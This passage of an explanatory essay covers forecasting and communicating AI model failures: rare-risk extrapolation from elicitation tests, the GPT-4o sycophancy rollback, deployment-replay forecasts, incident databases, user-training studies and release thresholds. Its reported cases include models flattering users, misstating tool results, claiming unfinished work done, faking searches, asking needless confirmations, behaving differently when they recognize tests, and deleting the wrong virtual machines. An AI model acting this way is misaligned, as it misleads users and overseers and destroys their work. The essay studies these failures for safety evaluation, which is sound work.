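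The line leads to three forecasts for a deployment with n queries. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among them, which the method estimates as Q(n). *Behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. *Aggregate risk* is the chance that the behavior appears at least once if the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

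Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure. If each of 100,000 independent queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to obtain instructions for making it. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on 10,000 or more. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average errors as factors, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

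| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50 | 250 |
| Behavior frequency | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 300 |

The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of that average. The method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

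To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one sentence, although a model can phrase harmful instructions in many ways. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 17 percentage points.

They also tried ordinary instructions, such as ones that set up a model as a medical or sales assistant, and forecast how likely the worst instruction was to make the model choose a power-seeking or similar option in a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 points, compared with 12 for forecasts that used the normal distribution. Forecasts matter most when no tested instruction has made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the advantage was smaller.

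All of this assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. That was true in the experiments, because Jones and colleagues split a single generated collection into two parts. But real users may find new uses for a model, and attackers change their queries when their first attempts fail. A fit to ten values also depends heavily on which queries are in the sample. If a dangerous kind of query makes up one in 5,000 requests, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the line will be based on other kinds.

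### A failure that users liked

The zero-failure calculation and the extrapolation both require someone to recognize a failure when it appears. OpenAI's tests didn't catch one in April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

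OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks made before an update was released. Automated tests of personality, general usefulness, and skills such as mathematics and coding mostly looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update.

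Some of the expert testers on staff who spent time talking to the model said its behavior felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time but had no release test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable numbers, and it released the update.

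The A/B test could not have been conclusive, however many users took part. The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test also relied on users' ratings and preferences, so it partly measured what the training had rewarded. Users in the test probably did receive sycophantic answers, but any they liked counted as successes.

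OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a release even when the A/B test results look good. It also planned to offer some versions early to volunteers and to announce even small updates. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix, because removing sycophancy completely would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

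### Replaying old conversations on a new model

OpenAI has since developed a way to test a new model on realistic requests before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A program picks a user's message at random from old ChatGPT conversations, keeps the conversation up to and including that message, and discards the old model's reply. The new model then writes its own reply. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checks it for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the same grader checks real conversations with it.

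To protect privacy, the researchers used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software removed identifying information first, and the published results contain only totals and comparisons. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5.

The table compares six of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened. The figures are rates per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

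| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished work when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

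The first two forecasts are impressive because both rates changed a great deal and replay predicted most of the change. The last forecast was 21 times too low. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it said emotional reliance was one of the problems it wasn't yet checking for before releases. OpenAI now checks for this, but the forecast was too low by a factor of three. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the versions studied.

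Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's usual test set of challenging prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, a type of disallowed content became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model version to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the challenging prompts predicted it in 7. Three of the six cases the prompts missed involved extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts couldn't show a change.

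The other method was to assume that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay did not beat this assumption for GPT-5.4. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance slightly favored the assumption. Among the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer on 8. But a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much, so the overall result is the fairer test.

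The researchers made some of the forecasts after GPT-5.4 was released. They registered a first set in March 2026, then improved their software and replaced the forecasts in April, when people were already using the model. They had not yet looked at the results from real use. The March forecasts didn't beat the previous rates overall either.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and the requests were the same, so any gap between the replay and real use had to come from the replay setup. These gaps explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less, at least over the few months between these releases.

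A close match between forecast and outcome doesn't show that the rates are right, because the same grader produced both. Most ordinary mistakes also fall outside the 20 categories. A reply counts as fabricated only if the model's written reasoning indicates that the information isn't true. If a model adds two fractions wrongly and its reasoning contains the same error, the grader should not count the answer as fabricated. To measure weak areas this way, a developer would need a grader that can tell whether answers are correct.

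### New and rare failures in replayed conversations

Replay can also reveal failures that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, the researchers examined it afterwards, and the behavior was fairly common.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Such a behavior could still occur almost 500 times in 100 million messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

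Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and were right 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An outside auditor could therefore get a rough idea of a model's behavior from old public data.

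### Forecasts in later safety reports

OpenAI now includes replay forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would claim unfinished work was done about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, but would produce disallowed sexual content about 40% more often (0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%). The cutoff for reporting a change was lenient enough that about one in ten categories with no real change would pass it by chance.

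The same card should have provided a check on the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI had changed its replay software so much in the meantime that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. A forecast is useful as evidence only if the developer keeps the measurement fixed until the forecast can be compared with the results.

Replay did better on coding work inside OpenAI. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission, and the company saw increases of similar size when it monitored internal use. In one incident, a user authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran the cleanup on three others, possibly destroying unsaved work. The match would be more impressive if the forecast had used only old data, but some of the replayed tasks came from employees'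 use of a nearly finished version of the same model.

Agents are harder to replay than chats because their work depends on files and websites that have since changed. OpenAI gives another language model a copy of the code as it was at the time and has it imitate the responses of the agent's tools. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on 54,218 internal coding tasks replayed this way. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

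A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use. Replayed chats seemed to avoid this problem in the earlier study. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same as for real conversations (5.4%) and far below the 99% or more for conventional tests. But in the coding replays, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring, but the exclusion could only remove tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion.

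### Failures that leave no record

Public incident reports cover more companies' systems than one developer's logs do. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept the 68 text conversations for which credible evidence and most or all of the exchange were available. In one, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist. More than a third of the incidents involved false or invented information. The paper attributed 76% to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to technical faults.

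They then tested whether moderation systems, which scan conversations for harmful content, would have caught these failures. For each conversation they made a corrected version with a harmless reply, to measure false alarms. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 8 of the 68 real failures and none of the corrected versions. LLM Guard flagged 52 of the failures but also 35 of the corrected versions. (The paper gives its false positive rate as 40%, which is the share of its flags that were wrong. It flagged 51% of the harmless conversations.)

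GPT-4o flagged 61 of the 68 failures and 5 corrected replies when its instructions listed the researchers' own categories of harm. It had some advantages, since the categories came from the same incidents and GPT-4o had drafted the corrected replies. The comparison runs filters on known failures, so it doesn't show how many of them a developer could have found by testing before release.

Reputational damage was the main harm to the deployer in almost 90% of the cases. This is unsurprising because the collection was built from public reports, and a wrong tax calculation that costs one person $200 rarely makes the news. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge this bias and warn against using their collection as a quantitative benchmark. Even where the law requires companies to report serious incidents, they would not have to report most ordinary wrong answers.

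Reports from users have a similar bias because a user has to notice an error to report it. Suppose users report one in ten obvious errors but only one in 1,000 subtle ones. If a model makes 1,000 obvious errors and 50,000 subtle ones, the developer receives 100 reports of obvious errors and 50 of subtle ones. Obvious errors then look twice as common as subtle ones, even though the model makes 50 times as many subtle errors. Subtle errors are also the most likely to lead to overreliance.

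OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users flagged factual errors. It reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors in these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged mistake. The company warns that error rates in such conversations are much higher than in normal use. The comparison may also overstate the improvement, because the conversations were selected for mistakes that earlier models made. A new model that is equally error-prone, but wrong about different things, would seem to have improved.

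Logs contain errors that nobody reported, but they leave out many kinds of use. The ChatGPT replays excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. A model could therefore be very bad at reading scanned contracts without any example appearing in the replayed conversations.

Logs also underrepresent tasks that users have given up on. The model described earlier fails 2% of routine requests and 60% of unusual ones, so it fails 4.9% overall when 5% of requests are unusual. If most users learn to avoid the unusual requests, and these drop to 0.5% of the total, the overall failure rate falls to 2.3% although the model hasn't changed.

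Now suppose the developer releases a better model that fails on only 40% of the unusual requests. Replaying the old conversations would give a forecast failure rate of 2.2%. But if users hear that the new model is better and unusual requests rise to 10% of the total, the model will fail on 5.8% of all requests. The developer could see this risk in advance only by testing the model on the tasks that people had stopped asking for.

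## Telling users where a model fails

A developer's discovery that a model is bad at fractions helps users only if they then solve fractions problems another way. To do that, they have to know about the weakness, recognize that their own problem is an example of it, and have a better way to get the answer. In experiments, even people who had just read about a model's weak areas often applied the warnings to the wrong questions, or had no better way to answer the questions the warnings did cover.

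### How people guess without help

Most users have no list of a model's weak areas, so they judge it by the answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks.

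For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. But BERT, a small language model trained on the responses, could predict which pairs would change them with an AUROC of 0.81. It predicted that people change their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

These habits can mislead people. Respondents who saw a model solve an economics problem correctly became more confident that it could add and multiply small whole numbers, but Llama-2 70B got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had already found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

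A more capable model can therefore give worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users who recognize the first model's limits give it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. If they assume the second model can do all three and ask it the same number of questions of each kind, a third of its answers will be wrong.

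To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. GPT-4 matched those predictions best of eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, it came last, with a score of 0.379 against 0.392 for the best model, Alpaca-7B. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes are serious.

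I don't think these scores show much difference. With that weighting, the score almost entirely reflects people's average doubt about questions the model gets wrong, so they would be a little over 60% confident in either model's wrong answers. The gap is also small for a sample of 500 question pairs. Someone who uses a model only when 99% sure wouldn't use either of them at 60% confidence.

How easy a task looks is only a partial guide to whether a model will get it right. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography, science and text editing, and asked people how hard the questions looked. The models failed more often on questions that looked hard, but they also failed on easy ones, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions.

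The later models in these families were also less likely to decline to answer, and gave wrong answers instead. In a second study, people checked the models' answers and often accepted wrong ones. Relying on their checks was reasonably safe only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, where anyone can verify the answer.

A supplement by Zhou and colleagues gives dozens of examples of similar problems in four newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problems are. Models have since become much more reliable on easy text questions. The best models made few errors on *Humanity's First Exam*, and most of the errors involved pictures. The studies of people's expectations predate these models, so they don't show how well users can now predict where the remaining errors are.

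### Lessons about weak areas

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether teaching could improve on people's guesses. Their IntegrAI method had found and described a set of regions, and they turned each one into a short lesson. Participants tried an example and learned whether their answer and the AI's were right. They then read a description of the region, advice on whether to use the AI there, and the accuracy of both people and the AI in that region. At the end, participants repeated the lessons they got wrong.

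In one study, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road photos with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered MMLU questions after seeing GPT-3.5's answer and a one-sentence explanation. The table shows average accuracy. "Recommendations" are advice shown beside each question after software matches the question to a region.

| Who answers | Traffic lights | MMLU |
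|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests) but made no difference on MMLU.

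Even the traffic-light result may be partly due to practice. People who took a simpler course, with regions found by Domino and no descriptions, reached 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues note that this was not a significant improvement over no lessons, but with about 50 people in each group, it isn't clearly worse than 82.6% either. Participants who took the lessons chose the AI's answer 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% for those who didn't, so the lessons didn't work by making people more wary.

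On MMLU, people without lessons already had some help. Everyone in both studies saw a card with the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on certain groups of examples, and GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote in its explanations that it couldn't answer. The lessons may also have been poor, since in Stringham and colleagues' tests IntegrAI did badly at recovering known weak areas.

A warning can also be accurate but unusable. The card for the traffic-light study reported that the AI's accuracy fell to 62% on images with one to four traffic lights. To apply that warning, users would have to know how many lights were in the image, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the AI.

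### Accuracy with help, or foresight?

Stringham and colleagues argue that measuring people's accuracy with the AI's help can hide successful teaching. Suppose a model gets 45% of a certain kind of question right, and a participant working alone gets 35%. Before a lesson on where the model fails, the participant copies its answers and scores 45%. Afterwards, they correctly expect the model to fail, work alone and score 35%, so their score drops even though the lesson worked. Another participant might learn the same thing but still copy the model because they have no better answer, and their score would stay at 45%.

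This could easily have happened on MMLU, where people working alone were 20 points less accurate than GPT-3.5. Conversely, if people trust a good system too little, a general push to use it more could raise their accuracy without improving their sense of where it fails.

Stringham and colleagues propose measuring whether people can foresee the model's errors. I think the right measure depends on what the user could do instead of relying on the model. Foreseeing errors is enough for someone who has a calculator or can call a lawyer. But someone who could only guess needs to know whether the model is worse than their own guess, and an error ratio doesn't show that.

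To test their measure, Stringham and colleagues reused the MMLU questions and descriptions from the earlier study. They gave 20 participants 20 questions each, including five that fitted none of the descriptions. For each question, participants chose whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain, and explained why, but they didn't have to answer the question itself. They then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, practiced applying them, and judged the same 20 questions again in a different order.

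Eighteen of the 20 participants improved. A paired t-test, which compares each person's two scores, gave p = 0.0009, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Cohen's d, which measures the size of a change relative to the spread in the scores, was 0.88, conventionally a large effect. Participants without graduate-level training in computer science gained 20 points on average, and those with it gained 11.

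### What the participants learned

The study had no control group that judged the questions twice without the lessons, so some of the gain could have come from thinking about the same questions again. The participants, doctoral students in language processing and their friends, might also have wanted to please the researchers. The researchers had first tried paid crowdworkers, but even after they rewrote the instructions, only two of six seemed to have understood the task. Ordinary users might have similar trouble.

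A bigger problem is that the answer key was the advice participants had just learned, since a caption in the paper describes their task as having to "select the correct options based on the onboarding". A participant who followed a wrong description of the model would still get credit. The study therefore shows that people can learn and apply the advice, which is necessary but not sufficient for foreseeing the model's errors.

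This matters most for the five questions that fitted no description, where the correct choice was "uncertain". Participants had no way to know this before the lessons, and they scored zero on these questions. Afterwards they scored 63%, which adds about 16 points to the total score across all 20 questions. The group that improved most gained 20 points, so the average gain was no more than that, and at least three-quarters of it came from these five questions. On the other 15, the lessons made little difference on average.

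That small average hides large changes in both directions:

| Subject | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| No matching description | 0% | 63% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Scores rose in ten of the categories in the full table. The descriptions named all ten except business ethics and the questions with no match. They named none of the four categories where scores fell, and participants seem to have matched those questions to the wrong advice. One description said that the model does well on questions related to sociology, and people may have thought this included moral scenarios. They expected the model to fail on 16 of the moral scenarios questions before the lessons and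 on only 3 afterwards. A warning about math and "quantitative calculations" may also have discouraged them from using the model for machine learning and statistics.

A correct description of a failure can still cause mistakes if it's unclear which questions it covers. Developers could test for this by asking people to sort new questions by whether the warning covers them. A better trial of teaching people where a model fails would randomly assign some of them to an unrelated lesson, use new questions for the second test, and score people's judgments against the model's actual answers.

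### General warnings and lessons

Other trials have tested general advice, which doesn't require users to match a question to a weak area. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) randomly assigned 400 people to see GPT-4o's advice in one of four forms: unchanged, with a reminder to verify the information, with highlights on words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability, or with the reasoning but not the answer. Before and after seeing the advice, which was often wrong, participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars.

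All three changes reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but they mostly made people follow good advice less as well. Bo and colleagues measure the balance with a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of helpful advice followed ÷ share of unhelpful advice followed

If people follow 60% of helpful advice and 40% of unhelpful advice, the ratio is 1.5. A warning that cuts these shares to 45% and 30% prevents a quarter of the overreliance, but the ratio is still 1.5 because people are no better at telling good advice from bad.

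Only the reminder improved the ratio significantly, and only on the logic questions. That result comes from two questions, so it may not hold for others. None of the changes significantly improved final accuracy. Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% with advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always known whether to trust themselves or GPT-4o.

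Highlighting uncertain words had the least effect on reliance. An improbable word may just be an unusual choice of wording, and a model can assign high probability to the words of a wrong answer. Showing users the model's own estimate of its success can also mislead them, since every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident.

Short lessons have had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high school seniors to a control group or to a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it goes wrong. The students then solved math puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were incorrect. They adopted 52.1% of the incorrect suggestions, and reading the text didn't reduce that share. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the trial,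 the text also made students more likely to ignore correct suggestions.

A longer, more practical course did better in a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. When the researchers suggested a prompt that left out important information, the workshop group accepted it 51.5% of the time and the others 66.7%. After accepting such a prompt, the workshop group asked follow-up questions in 59.2% of cases and the others in 27.9%. Timetables determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The researchers didn't measure whether pupils chose not to use the model at all.

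*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that lessons in prompting and AI literacy improved a model's advice but didn't stop users' mistakes from spreading into its replies.

Simply telling people to be suspicious can backfire. TRR 318, a German research center, reports that calls for skepticism tended to make people do worse on an image-classification task when the AI advice was unreliable. In some settings, too little trust is the larger problem. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) found that students working on quiz problems with ChatGPT ignored correct advice and got the answer wrong in 14.6% of cases, but followed incorrect advice in about 4%.

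Whether advice to check answers works also depends on who receives it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), a study of chatbot search, found that some people always checked the answers and others never did, even with fact-checking tools available. Giving people something they can check may help more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citations to sources were associated with less overreliance.

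### Warnings for particular requests

Most chatbots show the same disclaimer with every answer. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that users may stop noticing the disclaimer, or may trust the system more because they take it as a sign of honesty. In the worked example from the start, 800 of the 1,000 answers would not need the disclaimer.

If the warning appeared only on sums of fractions with different denominators, half of the flagged answers would be wrong, so users would have a much better reason to stop and check. But the other 170 wrong answers would carry no warning, and users might take that to mean they are correct.

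Software could decide when to show the warning, as it did in Mozannar and colleagues' experiment, so that users wouldn't have to match their own questions to a description. Recommendations shown without lessons raised average accuracy from 77.2% to 81.4% on traffic lights but lowered it from 75.0% to 69.8% on MMLU, where people also took about six seconds longer per question. Neither change in accuracy was significant after correction for multiple tests. Repeating the experiment using weak areas that had been confirmed on new questions would help show whether the problem was the advice itself or how people used it.

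## Acting on the findings before release

A warning about a weak area leaves users to recognize it and deal with it themselves. Before releasing a model, a developer can also train it on the weak area, arrange for another model or a person to handle requests in that area, restrict what the product does, or delay the release. A company that builds a product on someone else's model often can't retrain it, but it can take the other steps.

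### Training on the failures

A search for weak areas also produces training material, because each failed question usually comes with a reference answer. Cheng and colleagues trained six open models on about 1,000 examples from AutoDetect's searches, using GPT-4's answers as the target answers. They tested the models on benchmarks that had supplied none of the training questions. The table shows four of the models' scores before and after training.

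| Model | IFEval (following instructions) | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (harder maths) | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.3 → 42.5 | 18.9 → 25.9 | 2.5 → 4.7 | 13.4 → 18.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.2 → 51.8 | 51.9 → 65.0 | 6.5 → 12.6 | 31.7 → 36.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.1 → 72.6 | 75.4 → 79.9 | 23.9 → 27.1 | 55.5 → 61.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.9 → 79.1 | 92.2 → 92.4 | 42.3 → 46.9 | 79.3 → 81.1 |

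Every score rose, but the stronger Llama 3 models mostly gained less. On HumanEval, Llama 3 70B solved three more problems out of 164. All of these models are far weaker than the best current ones, which would have little to learn from GPT-4's answers. Human reviewers checked a sample of those answers and judged about one in eight incorrect, so the training may have taught the models some new mistakes.

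To check whether extra training of any kind would have raised the scores, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on questions from Self-Instruct, a common method that generates training examples without looking for weaknesses. Its IFEval score rose to 35.7, compared with 42.5 after training on AutoDetect's questions. On three of the four benchmarks, targeting the model's weaknesses accounted for more than half of the gain. Llama 2 7B also improved less from questions that GPT-3.5 had answered poorly than from questions found in a search for its own weaknesses.

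A search that finds a higher failure rate isn't necessarily more useful for training. Llama 2 7B failed 73% of the instruction-following questions from OPRO, a method that keeps refining its questions, and 57% of those from AutoDetect. But training on OPRO's questions raised the IFEval score only to 34.8. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to OPRO repeatedly exploiting the same few weaknesses.

Repeating the whole process brings smaller gains each time. Over three rounds of searching and training, Llama 2 13B's IFEval score rose from 34.3 to 43.3, then 45.4, then 47.1, which means the model still failed more than half of the prompts.

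### Whether the weakness has gone

A higher benchmark score shows that a model has improved in general, but not which of its weak areas have disappeared. Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM to test for this more directly. They trained a model on questions it had failed, mixed with others it had answered correctly so that it would keep its existing abilities. The model attempted each question eight times, and a judge model, GPT-5.2, rewarded the correct attempts.

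The researchers then tested two trained models on error-prone questions from ProbeLLM's searches and on ordinary benchmark questions. Scores on the error-prone questions improved as the training set grew to about 150 or 200 examples, then fell slightly with larger sets. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned narrow patterns from too many similar failures. Scores on the ordinary questions remained stable.

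This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the models lost the weaknesses or just learned the training examples. The paper's description of the experiment doesn't specify whether the researchers kept the error-prone test questions out of the training set. Even if they did, a test question from ProbeLLM's local search could be nearly identical to one the model was trained on.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 150 sums of fractions with denominators up to 12, and its score on such sums rises from 50% to 95%. The model may have learned to find a common denominator, or it may have memorized the answers for frequent pairs of denominators. Sums with denominators such as 17 and 23 would help show which. A recipe question that requires adding 1/2 cup and 1/3 cup would also help, since the old mistake could survive in questions that don't look like fraction exercises. If the score on large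 denominators is still only 60%, the developer should narrow the failure description to those sums rather than delete it.

Having a different model write the new questions would also help, because the model being tested can learn one tester's style. The developer should retest neighboring tasks too, because the model can lose a small skill while its overall score stays stable.

### Sending the request elsewhere

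If training doesn't remove the weakness, software can send difficult requests to a model that is more likely to handle them. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router that uses their probes, which predict a model's success from its internal activations before it answers. For each question, the router gives every available model a score and picks the highest:

score = predicted chance of success − λ × cost

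A model's score is its chance of success minus λ times its cost, where cost is on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a small model has an 85% chance of success at a cost of 0.1, and a large one has a 95% chance at a cost of 1. The small model scores higher when λ is 0.2 (0.83 to 0.75), and the large one scores higher when λ is 0.05 (0.90 to 0.845).

The router chose among two small models and GPT-OSS-20B at three settings for how long it reasons. It matched the best option's accuracy on the MATH benchmark (92%) at about 70% lower cost, and on the 2025 AIME contest (93.3%) at 37% lower cost. On GSM8K, it settled on a small model that got 94.5% right for $0.34, while GPT-OSS-20B at its highest setting got 94.4% for $2.40.

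The savings are mainly financial. On MATH, 8% of the answers were still wrong, and the router did not identify which ones. It also has to choose a model even when every model will probably fail. If one model has a 20% chance of success and another has 30%, the user still gets an answer that is probably wrong.

A router is a better safeguard if it can also pass requests to a person. The number of errors this catches depends on the predictor. Suppose a model would get 100 of 1,000 requests wrong, and the router sends the 200 with the lowest predicted chance of success to a person. In the table, the predictor's scores for successes and failures are assumed to follow two bell curves of equal width.

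| Predictor's AUROC | Errors caught | Errors let through | Right answers sent to a person | Error rate in the 800 automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 20 | 80 | 180 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 6.3% |
| 0.84 | 64 | 36 | 136 | 4.5% |

The last two rows are close to what ADeLe's assessor achieved on unfamiliar benchmarks and on familiar tasks. So if a person took on a fifth of the work on unfamiliar material, half of the errors would still get through. The probes also became less accurate when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, so a safeguard built on them would probably catch fewer errors when the model performs best.

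Handing a request to a person helps only if the person does better than the model. In the studies described earlier, people often accepted a model's wrong answers, so it may be safer not to show the person the model's answer.

### Restricting or documenting the use

Blocking a weak area protects users even if they ignore warnings, but it also removes correct answers. In the example at the start, blocking all 60 sums of fractions with different denominators would prevent 30 errors and lose 30 correct answers. The block would also miss any sum the software didn't recognize, such as one inside a recipe.

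Restricting the product can be more reliable than filtering requests. A company that wants to summarize contracts could give its staff a button that does only that, instead of a blank text box. Staff could not then ask the model to do other tasks, such as adding fractions, and the company could focus its tests on contracts. However, staff would also lose everything else the model does well.

Documentation informs people of a product's limits without changing the product. OpenAI's system cards from 2026, described earlier, do this for some kinds of misbehavior. The card for GPT-5.6 Sol forecast that one kind, disallowed sexual content, would become more common. Such a forecast is useful because a company deciding whether to upgrade can add its own safeguards. But these forecasts describe how a model behaves across all its conversations, so a law firm can't use them to find out whether the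 model misreads exceptions in merger agreements.

### Setting a threshold for release

To decide whether a weak area should delay a release, a developer can estimate the harm it would cause:

expected harm = requests in the area × failure rate × chance that the user misses the error × cost of a missed error

The figures below are invented and cover three areas within a million requests.

| Area | Requests | Failure rate | Failures | Missed by users | Cost of each missed error | Expected harm |
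|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine letters and summaries | 600,000 | 1% | 6,000 | 20% | $2 | $2,400 |
| Sums of fractions with different denominators | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 30% | $5 | $15,000 |
| Medicine doses for children | 500 | 10% | 50 | 60% | $5,000 | $150,000 |

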